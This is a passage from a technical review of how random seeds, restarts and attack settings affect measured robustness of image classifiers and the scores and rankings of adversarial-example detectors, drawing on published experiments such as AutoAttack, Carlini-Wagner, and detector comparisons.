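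They don't say whether this is a standard deviation or a range. If it is a standard deviation and the images are independent, the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the test set is about 25, where $p_i$ is the probability that a run breaks image $i$. No image can contribute more than 0.25, so at least about 100 images must have had an uncertain outcome. There could be many more if most of them broke very rarely or almost always.

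Restarts had a larger effect than repetition. With 40 steps of 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, robust accuracy fell slowly as the number of restarts grew:

| Restarts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62.7% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 62.4% |
| 14 | 62.3% |
| 20 | 62.3% |

The step size and number of steps mattered even more. Nine combinations of the two, each with five restarts, gave results between 62.5% and 63.4%. Two papers' results could therefore differ by 0.9 points solely because they tuned the attack differently. A difference that large between two runs of the same attack would be very surprising.

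Carmon and colleagues also retrained their classifier, and their main table reports 62.5% ± 0.1. The ± 0.1 is half the difference between the highest and lowest of three training runs, so it includes training-seed variance, though readers could easily mistake it for the variation between attacks. Retraining can have a much larger effect in other settings. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed in provable robustness by up to 83 points.

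Twenty restarts may still be too few. Carmon and colleagues mention another group's classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 57.4% in their own tests. An attack with 1,000 restarts had reduced it to 52.9%, but on only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. Sampling that many images gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the choice of images could account for some of the 4.5-point difference but probably not all of it.

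### Starting points that look different to the classifier

Restarts can only help if the attack reaches different points from each start. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) found that ordinary random starts give nearly identical logits. The researchers generated ten starting points for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the average distance between two sets of logits was 0.38. With output-diversified initialisation, the paper's proposed method, it was 6.41.

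The method begins at an ordinary random start. It then draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few steps, usually two, that push the logits in the direction of those weights:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k}\, w^\top Z(x_k))\big),$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $Z$ the logits, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the weight for "truck" is 0.8 and the weight for "cat" is −0.6, these steps raise the truck logit and lower the cat logit. PGD or Carlini-Wagner then starts from the resulting image. Another restart draws new weights, so it might begin by pushing the image toward "frog" instead.

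The researchers tested both kinds of start on adversarially trained classifiers. They ran PGD with 20 restarts per image and the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner with ten. For Carlini-Wagner, they kept the smallest successful perturbation. They repeated the whole procedure three times. The table shows the averages, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The paper does not define the ± values.

| Dataset | PGD, ordinary starts | PGD, diversified starts | Carlini-Wagner, ordinary starts | Carlini-Wagner, diversified starts |
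|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31 ± 0.02% | 90.21 ± 0.05% | 2.27 ± 0.00 | 2.25 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06 ± 0.02% | 44.45 ± 0.02% | 0.71 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 43.5 ± 0.0% | 42.3 ± 0.0% | 1.58 ± 0.00 | 1.32 ± 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, three runs of the ordinary attack gave almost the same result, but better starting points lowered robust accuracy by another 1.61 points, which is 80 times the reported spread. The results were consistent because all three runs missed the same kind of adversarial example.

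The Carlini-Wagner columns are among the few published measurements of how much that attack varies between random starts. The average distance appears very stable, but each figure is an average over 500 or 1,000 images and already uses the best of ten attempts. If the distance for each CIFAR-10 image varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 1,000 images would have a standard deviation of only 0.0016, which rounds to 0.00. The distances for individual images, and the detector scores that depend on them, could therefore be much less stable than the averages. The measured spread also doesn't apply to the many versions of Carlini-Wagner that draw no random numbers.

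A second experiment ran PGD with diversified starts five times at each of ten settings on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With 20 restarts, the highest and lowest robust accuracy among the five runs of each setting differed by 0.05 to 0.12 percentage points, or 5 to 12 images. The ten settings' averages differed by only 0.05 points, so a single run of each could not have shown which setting was best.

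The paper also reports 95% confidence intervals, which the researchers calculated without repeating the full attack. They ran 100 restarts on CIFAR-10, then drew 20 of these at random and calculated the best-of-20 robust accuracy. They did this 100 times. On MNIST they drew 1,000 restarts from 3,000. The intervals narrowed as the number of restarts grew.

This way of estimating attack-run variance takes little compute, but the draws overlap. Two samples of 1,000 from the same 3,000 restarts share about a third of their restarts, so their results differ less than those of two fresh sets would. If each draw included all 3,000, the interval would have zero width. The number of recorded restarts should therefore be several times larger than the number in each draw.

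Better starts can also change how defences compare. The researchers attacked six published defences on CIFAR-10 with one ordinary start, 20 ordinary starts, and 20 diversified starts. Going from one ordinary start to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points and left the top three in the same order. Diversified starts lowered it by up to another 17 points. The leading defence dropped from 61.93% to 57.43% and fell behind the runner-up, which dropped only from 60.77% to 59.93%. The third-placed defence dropped from 56.49% to 39.52%, the lowest of the six.

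Some differences between attacks are so small that chance matters. With more steps, the new method reduced one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 44.00% ± 0.01, three images lower than the 44.03% reached by the best earlier attack, which was reported without a spread. The new attack's more convincing advantage is that it needed only a fiftieth of the computation.

### AutoAttack and its random parts

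The classifiers in these experiments are now old, and researchers have mostly stopped relying on PGD alone to rank defences. The usual test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that none of the earlier ones has broken:

1. APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a specific wrong label as the target, repeated for each of the most likely wrong labels.
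3. FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image. AutoAttack uses a targeted version.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it helps.

All four attacks in AutoAttack can start from a random point. APGD and Square Attack draw this point from the full perturbation budget, and FAB draws it from half the budget. Square Attack also draws random numbers throughout its search, so it would still depend on the seed without a random start. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so its result should vary less than that of any single attack.

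In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested how much each part of an attack contributes. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three strong adversarially trained classifiers and a fourth whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attacker. They ran the attacks with and without random starts, and with and without averaging the gradient over several random transformations of the image.

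These two options give four combinations, all with the same fixed seed. The table shows the lowest and highest number of images broken across the four combinations at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The counts are out of all 1,000 images and appear to include those the classifier already got wrong.

| Classifier | First APGD only | Both APGD attacks | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 283–286 | 322 | 322–323 |
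| PreActResNet-18 | 387–389 | 414–415 | 414–415 |
| XCiT-L12, a vision transformer | 400–403 | 418–420 | 419–421 |
| Sparse ResNet-18 with obfuscated gradients | 643–657 | 756–767 | 862–867 |

On the first three classifiers, the full attack's result varied by at most two images. Random starts sometimes made the result slightly worse. For the vision transformer, the first APGD attack broke 403 images when it started at the original image and 400 when it started at a random point.

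Melis and colleagues changed the attack's options and kept the seed fixed, so these ranges do not measure seed variance. Measurements of how much AutoAttack varies between seeds on a fixed classifier are hard to find. But moving the starting point from the original image to a random point in the allowed region is at least as large a change as moving it between two random points. If that move alters the outcome for only one or two images in 1,000, a new seed probably has a similarly small effect on the total. Two runs that each break 414 images could still break different ones, and comparing totals would miss this.

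The fourth classifier behaves differently. With the first APGD attack alone, the results of the four combinations spanned a range of 14 images, or 1.4 percentage points. Adding targeted APGD reduced the range only to 11 images. Square Attack then broke around 100 more images and reduced the range to five, probably because it doesn't depend on the misleading gradients and so could break many of the images APGD had missed, regardless of which ones they were.

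For the three ordinary robust classifiers, FAB and Square Attack added almost nothing, but they raised the number of passes through the network per image from 1,200–1,500 to 5,700–6,700. Melis and colleagues therefore question whether the full sequence is worth running on such models. It is a useful check on a classifier that has not been tested before, because only a comparison of several attacks can reveal that the gradients are misleading.

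### Recent restart checks

Researchers still often use PGD with a single start and add a smaller experiment with restarts to check that their conclusion holds. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* compares ordinary image models with versions that use differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another to remove noise. In the main experiments, the version with differential attention was usually easier to attack. With three random starts per input, attack success rates rose on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and COCO, but the pattern stayed the same.

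The check supports the general pattern better than it supports each individual comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, which was not among the datasets in the restart experiment, PGD with a budget of 2/255 succeeded on 38.66% of attempts against one model and 38.57% against the other. With a budget of 1/255, the rates were 28.22% and 23.09%. The paper gives no spread for either comparison. A few restarts or a new seed could easily reverse the one at 2/255, but probably not the one at 1/255.

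Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, ran a similar check on a different kind of model, a small network that guides robots across a grid. At each step, the network receives a 5-by-5 view of a robot's surroundings, encoded as 75 values, and chooses one of five actions, so it is in effect a classifier. PGD alters the view to make the network choose a different action. A robot succeeds if it reaches its goal in time.

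Ahmed compared an undefended network with two defended ones and reported the lowest success rate from five random starts. This was between 3 and 8 points below the rate with a single start. The ranking didn't change at either of the two budgets:

| Network | Success at budget 0.20 | Success at budget 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adversarial training | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial training plus a smoothness penalty | 82.5% | 75.8% |

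Each rate comes from 30 episodes with four robots each, or 120 robots. The gap between the two defended networks at the smaller budget is four robots. If the 120 outcomes were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the order of these two networks is uncertain even though it did not change with restarts. The 33-point advantage over the undefended network at the larger budget is much too large for this sampling error to matter.

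Part of the drop of 3 to 8 points may also be a statistical effect. If five runs have the same expected success rate and differ only by chance, the lowest will on average be 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. A best-of-5 result would normally be even lower than the lowest overall rate.

Ahmed also reports a worst-case success rate of 77.5% ± 6.0 for the best method. The spread comes from repeating the final stage of training with three seeds, which gave 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. Each seed produced a different network, so the ± 6.0 measures variation from training, not from the attack.

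### Which loss surfaces make seeds matter

The loss surface is the loss as a function of the pixel values. PGD climbs this surface from its starting point, so the shape of the surface determines whether different starting points lead to different outcomes. Mosbach and colleagues plotted how the loss varied as they changed an image along two random directions.

With clean logit pairing on MNIST, the loss surface had many peaks. A search that climbs the nearest peak often stops at a low one where the classifier is still right, and only a few starts lead to a high one. Restarts reduced this classifier's robust accuracy from 29.1% to 4.1%. With adversarial logit pairing on CIFAR-10, the surface was smoother, and 100 restarts only reduced robust accuracy from 11.7% to 10.7%.

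A classifier can have an irregular surface without being weak. On MNIST, adversarial logit pairing produced a peak at the original image, which can hinder an attack that starts there, but robust accuracy was still 88.9% after 10,000 random starts. Plots like these show only two directions out of 784 for an MNIST image, so they can miss both peaks and easy routes to an adversarial example.

Gradient-free attacks do not reliably solve the problem. Square Attack helped on the classifier with obfuscated gradients, but Mosbach and colleagues had less success with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss at many random nearby points. With one start, SPSA reduced the robust accuracy of logit squeezing to only 54.1%, while well-tuned PGD reduced it to 39.0% with one start.

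A more direct check is to run perhaps 100 starts on a sample of images and record each start's final margin, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true label's logit. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive. If an image's margins are all well above zero or all well below it, another seed is unlikely to change the outcome. If they lie on both sides of zero, the outcome depends on the seed. A wide spread below zero also suggests that further restarts might succeed.

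An attack's success rate on undefended classifiers may not depend on the seed. In experiments by Mosbach and colleagues, one start of PGD with the usual settings reduced the robust accuracy of undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers to 0.0%. Detectors often protect such classifiers, and detection results can vary between runs even when the attack's success rate does not.

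## How attack runs and settings change detector scores

Two attack runs can break exactly the same images and still give a detector two different results, because the detector scores the altered images themselves. A new run can affect the result by four routes:

- It ends at a different altered version of each image.
- It succeeds on a different set of images, and many papers score a detector only on the successes.
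- It may supply the adversarial images on which a researcher trains the detector.
- The detector may run an attack of its own on every input, and that attack can vary too.

Changing the attack's settings, such as the number of steps, affects the result through the same mechanisms. The published effects of settings are far larger than the few published for random starts.

### A different image to score

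Mądry and colleagues found that the perturbations from different PGD runs on one image are almost perpendicular to each other. A detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability may still give the resulting images about the same score, while one that uses the pixels or the classifier's inner layers may score them quite differently.

A detector's scores for single images can vary a lot between runs while its true positive rate (TPR) hardly changes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 adversarial images score so close to the threshold that each is flagged in half of all runs. If the images are independent, the number flagged has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or 3.5 images, so the TPR has a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. Another run could easily reverse the ranking of two detectors whose TPRs differ by 0.3 points, but it would almost certainly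 not reverse a two-point lead.

### A different set of images to score

Researchers often leave failed attacks out of a detector's test, because accepting an image that the classifier still gets right does no harm. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, Long, Lin and Yang (2024) kept only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far scored their verifier on 1,000 successful attacks in each test. But selecting images this way makes the test set depend on the attack run.

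In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the attack always breaks 400, never breaks another 400, and breaks each of the remaining 200 with probability 0.3. Suppose detector A catches 90% of successful attacks on the 400 images that always break and 50% on the 200 that sometimes do, while detector B catches 82% and 78%, respectively.

| | One run | Best of ten restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successful attacks | 460 | 594 |
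| TPR of detector A | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| TPR of detector B | 81.5% | 80.7% |

B moved ahead because the restarts added 134 images from the group on which A does badly. Neither detector got better or worse on either group. Repeating the single run with new seeds would not have revealed the change in ranking, because the number of uncertain images that break has a standard deviation of 6.5, and a change of that size moves A's TPR by only about half a point.

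Real detectors may well do better on one of these groups than on the other. An image with an uncertain outcome probably has its nearest adversarial example close to the limit of the budget, so a successful attack may leave the wrong class scoring only slightly above the correct one. A detector that looks for low confidence would then catch a larger share of these images than of the easy ones.

Selection matters little when nearly every attack succeeds. The attacks on the verifier had success rates between 96.4% and about 100%, so few images could enter or leave the test. Selection matters much more for adversarially trained classifiers, on which PGD often fails for half of the images or more.

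### Training on the attack's output

Long and colleagues compared their detector, DSS, with seven others. DSS repeatedly erases small parts of an image, fills them in with a second network, and measures how much the image and the classifier's output change. For each detector, the researchers took measurements from clean, noisy and adversarial images. They used 80% of the measurements to train a logistic regression that produces the final score, and the other 20% to test it, so one attack run supplied both the training and test data. Repeating the whole procedure would mix the effects of retraining the detector and changing the test images. To separate these effects, a researcher could save the trained regression and test it on new attack runs.

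The choice of training attack can greatly change a detector's score. In a second experiment, Long and colleagues trained the regressions on images from the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and tested them on other attacks. The table shows AUROCs for PGD images on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing its colour depth. The other two competing detectors measure how unusual the values in the classifier's inner layers are, and one of them also measures the classifier's uncertainty.

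| Detector | Trained on PGD | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.298 |
| DSS | 0.994 | 0.944 |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.979 | 0.027 |
| Feature Squeezing | 0.977 | 0.943 |

An AUROC of 0.027 is worse than guessing. The measurements still separated the two groups, but the regression had learned the wrong direction, so reversing its output would give 0.973. Feature Squeezing came last of these four when the training used PGD, but second, almost level with DSS, when it used FGSM.

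Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 verifier shows the same dependence. Its AUROC against detector-aware PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.66% to 0.98% when they left the detector-aware images out of its training.

These experiments changed the kind of training attack, which is a much bigger change than a new seed. Nobody seems to have measured how much a detector varies when only the seed of its training attack changes.

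### Detectors that run an attack themselves

A thorough Carlini-Wagner run with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to zero ends just past the decision boundary. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) uses this to detect the attack. Its detector runs a second Carlini-Wagner attack on each input image and measures how far that attack moves the image. An already attacked image needs only a tiny change to cross back over the boundary, while a clean image is usually farther from it.

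For example, suppose a clean image is 0.50 from the boundary. A thorough attack moves it 0.51, so the counter-attack has to move it back only about 0.01. An attack that ends too early might move it 0.70, so the counter-attack has to move it back about 0.20. Some clean images are also that close to a boundary.

The paper has a proof for the $L_2$ version. Let $x^*$ be the boundary point to which the first attack converges, and suppose the attack stops within a small distance $\delta$ of it. If the network is piecewise linear, the steps are small and a few other conditions hold, the counter-attack stays within $3\delta$ of $x^*$, so it changes the attacked image by at most $4\delta$. The distance from a clean image to the boundary doesn't depend on $\delta$. As the first attack runs longer, $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, and in the limit the detector separates clean and attacked images perfectly.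 In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ordinary settings, the highest AUROC was 99.73%.

An attack that uses a positive $\kappa$, or returns the first adversarial image it finds, leaves the image further past the boundary, so it should be harder to detect this way than an attack that stops just past it. Chance can also change how far past the boundary the image ends up. If the boundary is 0.50 away and two runs move the image 0.51 and 0.52, the attack distances differ by only 2%, but the counter-attack's distance doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. This doesn't affect the AUROC if every clean image scores above 0.10, but it may if some clean images are very close to a boundary.

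The counter-attack can also add randomness. If it starts at a random point, the detector may give the same saved image a different score each time. Many versions of Carlini-Wagner use no random numbers, so a detector built on one of them should give nearly the same score every time.

### Choosing among restarts

When a program runs PGD from several random starts, it often keeps the image with the highest classifier loss, which may not be the hardest one to detect. Suppose three restarts on one image give the following results. A positive margin means the classifier is wrong, and the detector flags scores above 0.50.

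| Restart | Classifier margin | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.92 | Fools the classifier, but the detector flags it |
| B | 2.0 | 0.35 | Fools the classifier and escapes the detector |
| C | −0.5 | 0.10 | Escapes the detector, but the classifier is right |

Suppose three restarts of an attack produce inputs A, B and C. If the researcher keeps the input that does the most damage to the classifier, they choose A, and the detector gets credit for catching the attack. If they keep the input with the lowest detector score, they choose C, which doesn't fool the classifier. An attacker who can check both the classifier and the detector would submit B, which fools the classifier and evades the detector.

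The order of the restarts can also matter, because some attack programs stop working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. If one restart produces an example that the detector catches and another produces one that it misses, such a program returns whichever it finds first. The detector's result on that image then depends on the seed, even though both examples fool the classifier.

Checking the classifier and the detector separately can also mislead. Without restart B, one restart would still fool the classifier and another would still escape the detector. A researcher who combined these results would count the image as broken, although no single altered image would do both.

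To judge a detector against a persistent attacker, the researcher should therefore look only at restarts that fool the classifier, and keep the one with the lowest detector score. Suppose each restart fools the classifier with probability 0.8, and a tenth of those successes escape the detector. A single restart then does both with probability 0.08, and the chance that at least one of ten independent restarts does both is

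$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{10} = 57\%.$$

If the researcher instead keeps the restart with the highest classifier loss, and the loss is unrelated to the detector's score, only about 10% of the kept images escape detection. The same ten restarts can thus make the detector look strong or weak, depending on how the researcher chooses among them.

The loss may well be related to the detector's score, but the direction of the relationship depends on the detector. If a detector flags low confidence, the image from the restart with the highest loss may be the hardest to detect, because the classifier often assigns high confidence to a wrong label for that image. A detector that flags unusual patterns in the inner layers may detect the same image easily.

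A detector-aware attack can also make images easier to detect as it optimises harder. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) tested a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, using attacks that maximised the classifier's loss minus an equally weighted penalty for detection. The transferred detector's AUROC was 0.874 against 20-step PGD and 0.912 against a more elaborate 100-step attack modelled on APGD. A detector trained from scratch showed the same pattern, with 0.810 and 0.877. One possible reason is that an attack can keep increasing the classifier's loss after the image is already misclassified. This can raise the combined objective even if the penalty for detection grows too, but it is of no further use to the attacker.

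Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, found that attacks using a combined loss tended to get stuck at a point where the classifier's answer kept switching between right and wrong while the detector still flagged the image. They replaced the combined loss with a rule that each step attacks the classifier if its answer is right, and the detector if the classifier is already wrong. This attack was more effective.

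### Ten random starts against one detector

Yin and colleagues also made one of the few published measurements of how random starts affect a detector's AUROC. Their system has a separate detector for each class. If the classifier labels an image "airplane", the airplane detector checks whether the image really looks like an airplane. They trained each detector on natural images of its own class and PGD-altered images of other classes.

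They then used PGD to make images from other classes look natural to the detector. They compared a fixed start with ten random starts for two versions of the airplane detector with different $L_\infty$ budgets. For MNIST, they compared a fixed start with 50 random restarts.

| Detector | Fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 | 0.9866 | 0.9866 |
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 0.9234 | 0.9233 |
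| MNIST, $L_\infty$ budget 0.5 | 0.99830 | 0.99776 |
| MNIST, $L_2$ budget 5.0 | 0.99578 | 0.99501 |

On CIFAR-10, the starting point made almost no difference. A drop of 0.0001 means that one more pair in 10,000 is misordered. The MNIST changes are also small in absolute terms, but the share of misordered pairs rose by about a third for the first detector and by 18% for the second. At a very strict false-positive limit, such a change could visibly affect the TPR.

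These numbers don't show how much the AUROC would vary from seed to seed. The paper gives no spread and doesn't explain how the results from the ten starts were combined. If only the most harmful start for each image was kept, the result suggests that nearly every start leads to an equally good attack. If the starts were averaged, a few very successful ones could be hidden.

The test conditions were also favourable. The attack only had to fool the detector, so it had no conflicting goals, and the detectors were adversarially trained, which often makes the loss surface smoother. The result may not hold for detectors without such training, or for attacks that must also fool a classifier.

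Changing the attack's settings affected the same detectors more than changing its starting point did. For the airplane detector with a budget of 8/255, five combinations of step size and number of steps gave AUROCs from 0.9203 to 0.9234. That range is 31 times the difference between the fixed start and the ten random starts. The AUROC varied even more between classes, from 0.789 to 0.955 across the ten class detectors.

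Yin and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they changed the step size in training. They trained one detector on PGD attacks with steps of 0.5 and another on PGD attacks with steps of 1.0, both with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale.

| Test attack | Trained with steps of 0.5 | Trained with steps of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5 | 0.9866 | 0.9965 |
| 40 steps of 0.1 | 0.9892 | 0.8848 |

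The second detector appears slightly better than the first under the coarser test attack but is much worse under the finer one. New seeds for the coarser attack would probably not have revealed this. The finer attack was a little less effective against the first detector, so no single setting was the strongest test for both.

### How confident the adversarial image is

When Carlini-Wagner runs with $\kappa = 0$, the two highest logits end up almost equal, so the classifier's highest class probability is at most about 50%. With $\kappa = 8$ and ten classes, the wrong label's logit is at least 8 higher than every other logit, so the classifier gives that label a probability of at least 99.7%. A detector that flags low confidence should catch many of the $\kappa = 0$ examples and almost none of the $\kappa = 8$ examples.

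Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested three detectors in this way. One existing detector used the classifier's highest probability, and another used its uncertainty when parts of the network are switched off at random. The new detector compared the classifier's outputs for an image and its mirror image, because mirroring usually doesn't change a correct classification. On ImageNet, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 hardly changed the average perturbation size but made both existing detectors much worse, while the new detector's AUROC stayed close to 1. On CIFAR-10, higher values of $\kappa$ lowered the existing detectors' AUROC to about 0.5 or below.

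A higher $\kappa$ can also help a detector. Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, compared Feature Squeezing with their own detector, which distorts the image in several ways and compares the classifier's outputs with the average outputs for the predicted class. The table shows both detectors' AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for detector-blind attacks.

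| Attack | Feature Squeezing | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 82.34% | 96.58% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 86.62% | 95.57% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0.9$ | 89.45% | 95.31% |
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | 88.89% | 84.17% |
| FGSM, budget 0.04 | 74.90% | 67.52% |

The new detector leads by 14 points against Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$, but raising $\kappa$ to 0.9 cuts the lead to 6 points. Against FGSM with a budget of 0.01, Feature Squeezing leads by 5 points. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough to keep the sampling error of each AUROC to a few tenths of a point. On a set of traffic signs, the order also changes with the FGSM budget, with Feature Squeezing leading by 1.2 points at 0.01 and trailing by 0.5 points at 0.04.

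Feature Squeezing probably improved because the classifier was more confident in its wrong labels at higher $\kappa$. In this experiment, its average confidence rose from 45% to 64% as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 0.9. When simplifying the image switches the prediction back to the true label, the probabilities change only moderately if the classifier was already unsure. They change more if it was confident, which makes the switch easier to detect.

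The attacks also had different success rates. The classifier still labeled 21% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly after FGSM with a budget of 0.01, compared with 13% after Carlini-Wagner. If Cennamo and colleagues left the failed attacks in their test sets, both detectors were penalized for accepting images that didn't fool the classifier, and more often under FGSM.

### How long the attack runs

Long and colleagues varied the number of Carlini-Wagner steps from 10 to 10,000 and scored eight detectors on CIFAR-10. Two detectors, one based on Mahalanobis distance and one on distances between neighbouring images in the network's inner layers, got notably worse as the number of steps grew. Four others, including Feature Squeezing, did poorly when the number of steps was small. DSS stayed at about the same high level throughout. The ranking of detectors could therefore differ between a test that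 uses only 10 steps and one that uses only 10,000.

The number of steps changes both the adversarial images and which images are in the test set, because the comparison includes only successful attacks. After ten steps, Carlini-Wagner may have succeeded on only the easiest images. After thousands, it has succeeded on more images and also moved the easy ones closer to the decision boundary. The curves combine these two effects. To separate them, the researchers would have had to score all the detectors on the images where every version of the attack succeeded.

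They also used the Torchattacks library with mostly default settings. Because of that library's early stopping, many images may never have reached 10,000 steps.

The size of the PGD budget also affected the ranking. At 1/255, Feature Squeezing was slightly better than DSS. From 2/255 to 6/255, DSS was the best of the eight detectors. From 8/255 upwards, DSS and four others all did very well, so their scores differed little.

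These comparisons are all from 2024 or earlier. The attack mattered just as much for the verifier in November 2026, but its effect was less predictable because it varied by dataset. Carlini-Wagner images were harder to detect than PGD images on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On SVHN, the AUROC was 71.5% for Carlini-Wagner and 80.8% for PGD. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, PGD images were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 79.9%, compared with 87.9% for Carlini-Wagner.

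### The ten detectors of 2017

A 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner is the best-known demonstration that the choice of attack can determine whether a detector appears to work. They tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, first with an attack that did not take the detector into account and then with attacks designed for each detector. The networks they used are long out of date, but later researchers have copied the method many times.

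Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the detector-blind attack. One of the six was a second network that used the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of images from two simple attacks, but against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 it caught only 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner had trouble training this detector and tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights. The 81% comes from the best version they could train, so a typical training run might score lower.

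Another detector estimated how typical an image's inner-layer values were for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals they came from. A different detector compared images by their principal components, the directions in which the pixel values vary most. It worked on MNIST simply because the attack had made the border pixels slightly positive, and those pixels are nearly always exactly zero in natural MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, natural and adversarial images had no detectable difference.

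All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two added more, but only on simple datasets. Attackers sometimes needed more than one attempt to succeed. One detector ran the classifier 30 times with parts of the network switched off at random, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. The first detector-aware attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images.

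The reason was a badly scaled loss. The measure of variation came from the classifier's probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of the constant $c$ worked well. Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss and defeated the detector.

Detector-aware attacks can also add randomness that the original attack doesn't have. To attack the detector based on typical inner-layer values, Carlini and Wagner had to compute its score at every step, which normally involves the whole training set. They sped this up by using a random sample of 100 training images, so the result can depend on which images are sampled.

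In 2019, Bahat and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to their mirror-image detector, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images. The detector missed 2% of the attacks that did not take it into account and 100% of those that included it in their objective. Including it about doubled the average perturbation, which was still too small to notice.

Bahat and colleagues then sharpened the probabilities by dividing the logits by 0.12. Only 53% of attacks now succeeded, and these needed perturbations ten times as large as those of detector-blind attacks. Part of this improvement may not be real. Dividing by such a small number pushes most probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, where the gradients almost vanish, so the attack may have failed because it had too little gradient to follow. An attack with a better loss might have done much better, as one did against the detector with the 60%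 result.

### Separating the seed from everything else

To measure how much attack-run variance affects detector rankings, a researcher would have to rerun PGD or Carlini-Wagner with new seeds, keep everything else the same, and score several detectors on each run. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, and none has turned up from 2025 or 2026.

*RAID* (2025) comes fairly close to measuring how PGD's random starts affect detector scores. Its detectors have a different task, flagging AI-generated pictures, and PGD alters the pictures to mislead them. In one experiment, the researchers ran PGD with three random starts for each combination of settings and tested seven detectors on 1,000 images. But they report only one average and one standard deviation for all the starts and detectors together, so readers cannot separate the effect of the random starts from differences between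 the detectors.

The GraphRectify experiments tested every detector on the same images and with the same random starting points. This removes only the luck that the attacks share, so Vashagh and Razavi-Far go slightly too far when they conclude that attack randomness cannot explain the differences between detectors. Because their attacks were detector-aware, searches against two detectors follow different paths even from the same starting point, and a start that helps one attack may hinder the other.

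The new detector had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for the one trained from scratch, and scored higher with all three seeds. Its average lead was 0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Each seed also changed the training of the models, so the standard deviation includes training-seed variance. The lead also depended on the attack. It was 0.064 under PGD, but there was no lead under FGSM.

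The verifier's results allow a rough estimate of how much the attack itself contributes to the variation in scores. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier with three detector-aware $L_\infty$ attacks: PGD, APGD, and a version of AutoAttack followed by PGD. On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs averaged over three training seeds were 79.10%, 79.06% and 79.16%. If the three attacks are equally strong and each test adds independent attack noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, an average over three tests has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$. The range of three such averages is typically 1.69 times that, or almost $\sigma$. The observed range of 0.10 points therefore suggests that $\sigma$ is about 0.1 points.

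| Dataset | Estimated attack noise in AUROC (points) | Standard deviation over training seeds, PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| SVHN | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| STL-10 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

This is a crude estimate from three numbers per dataset. If the attacks used the same random starts, some of the noise would cancel and the estimate would be too low. Real differences in strength between the attacks could make it too high or, by coincidence, too low. Still, for this detector, repeating the attack probably changes the AUROC by a few tenths of a point at most, while retraining the models changes it by one or two points.

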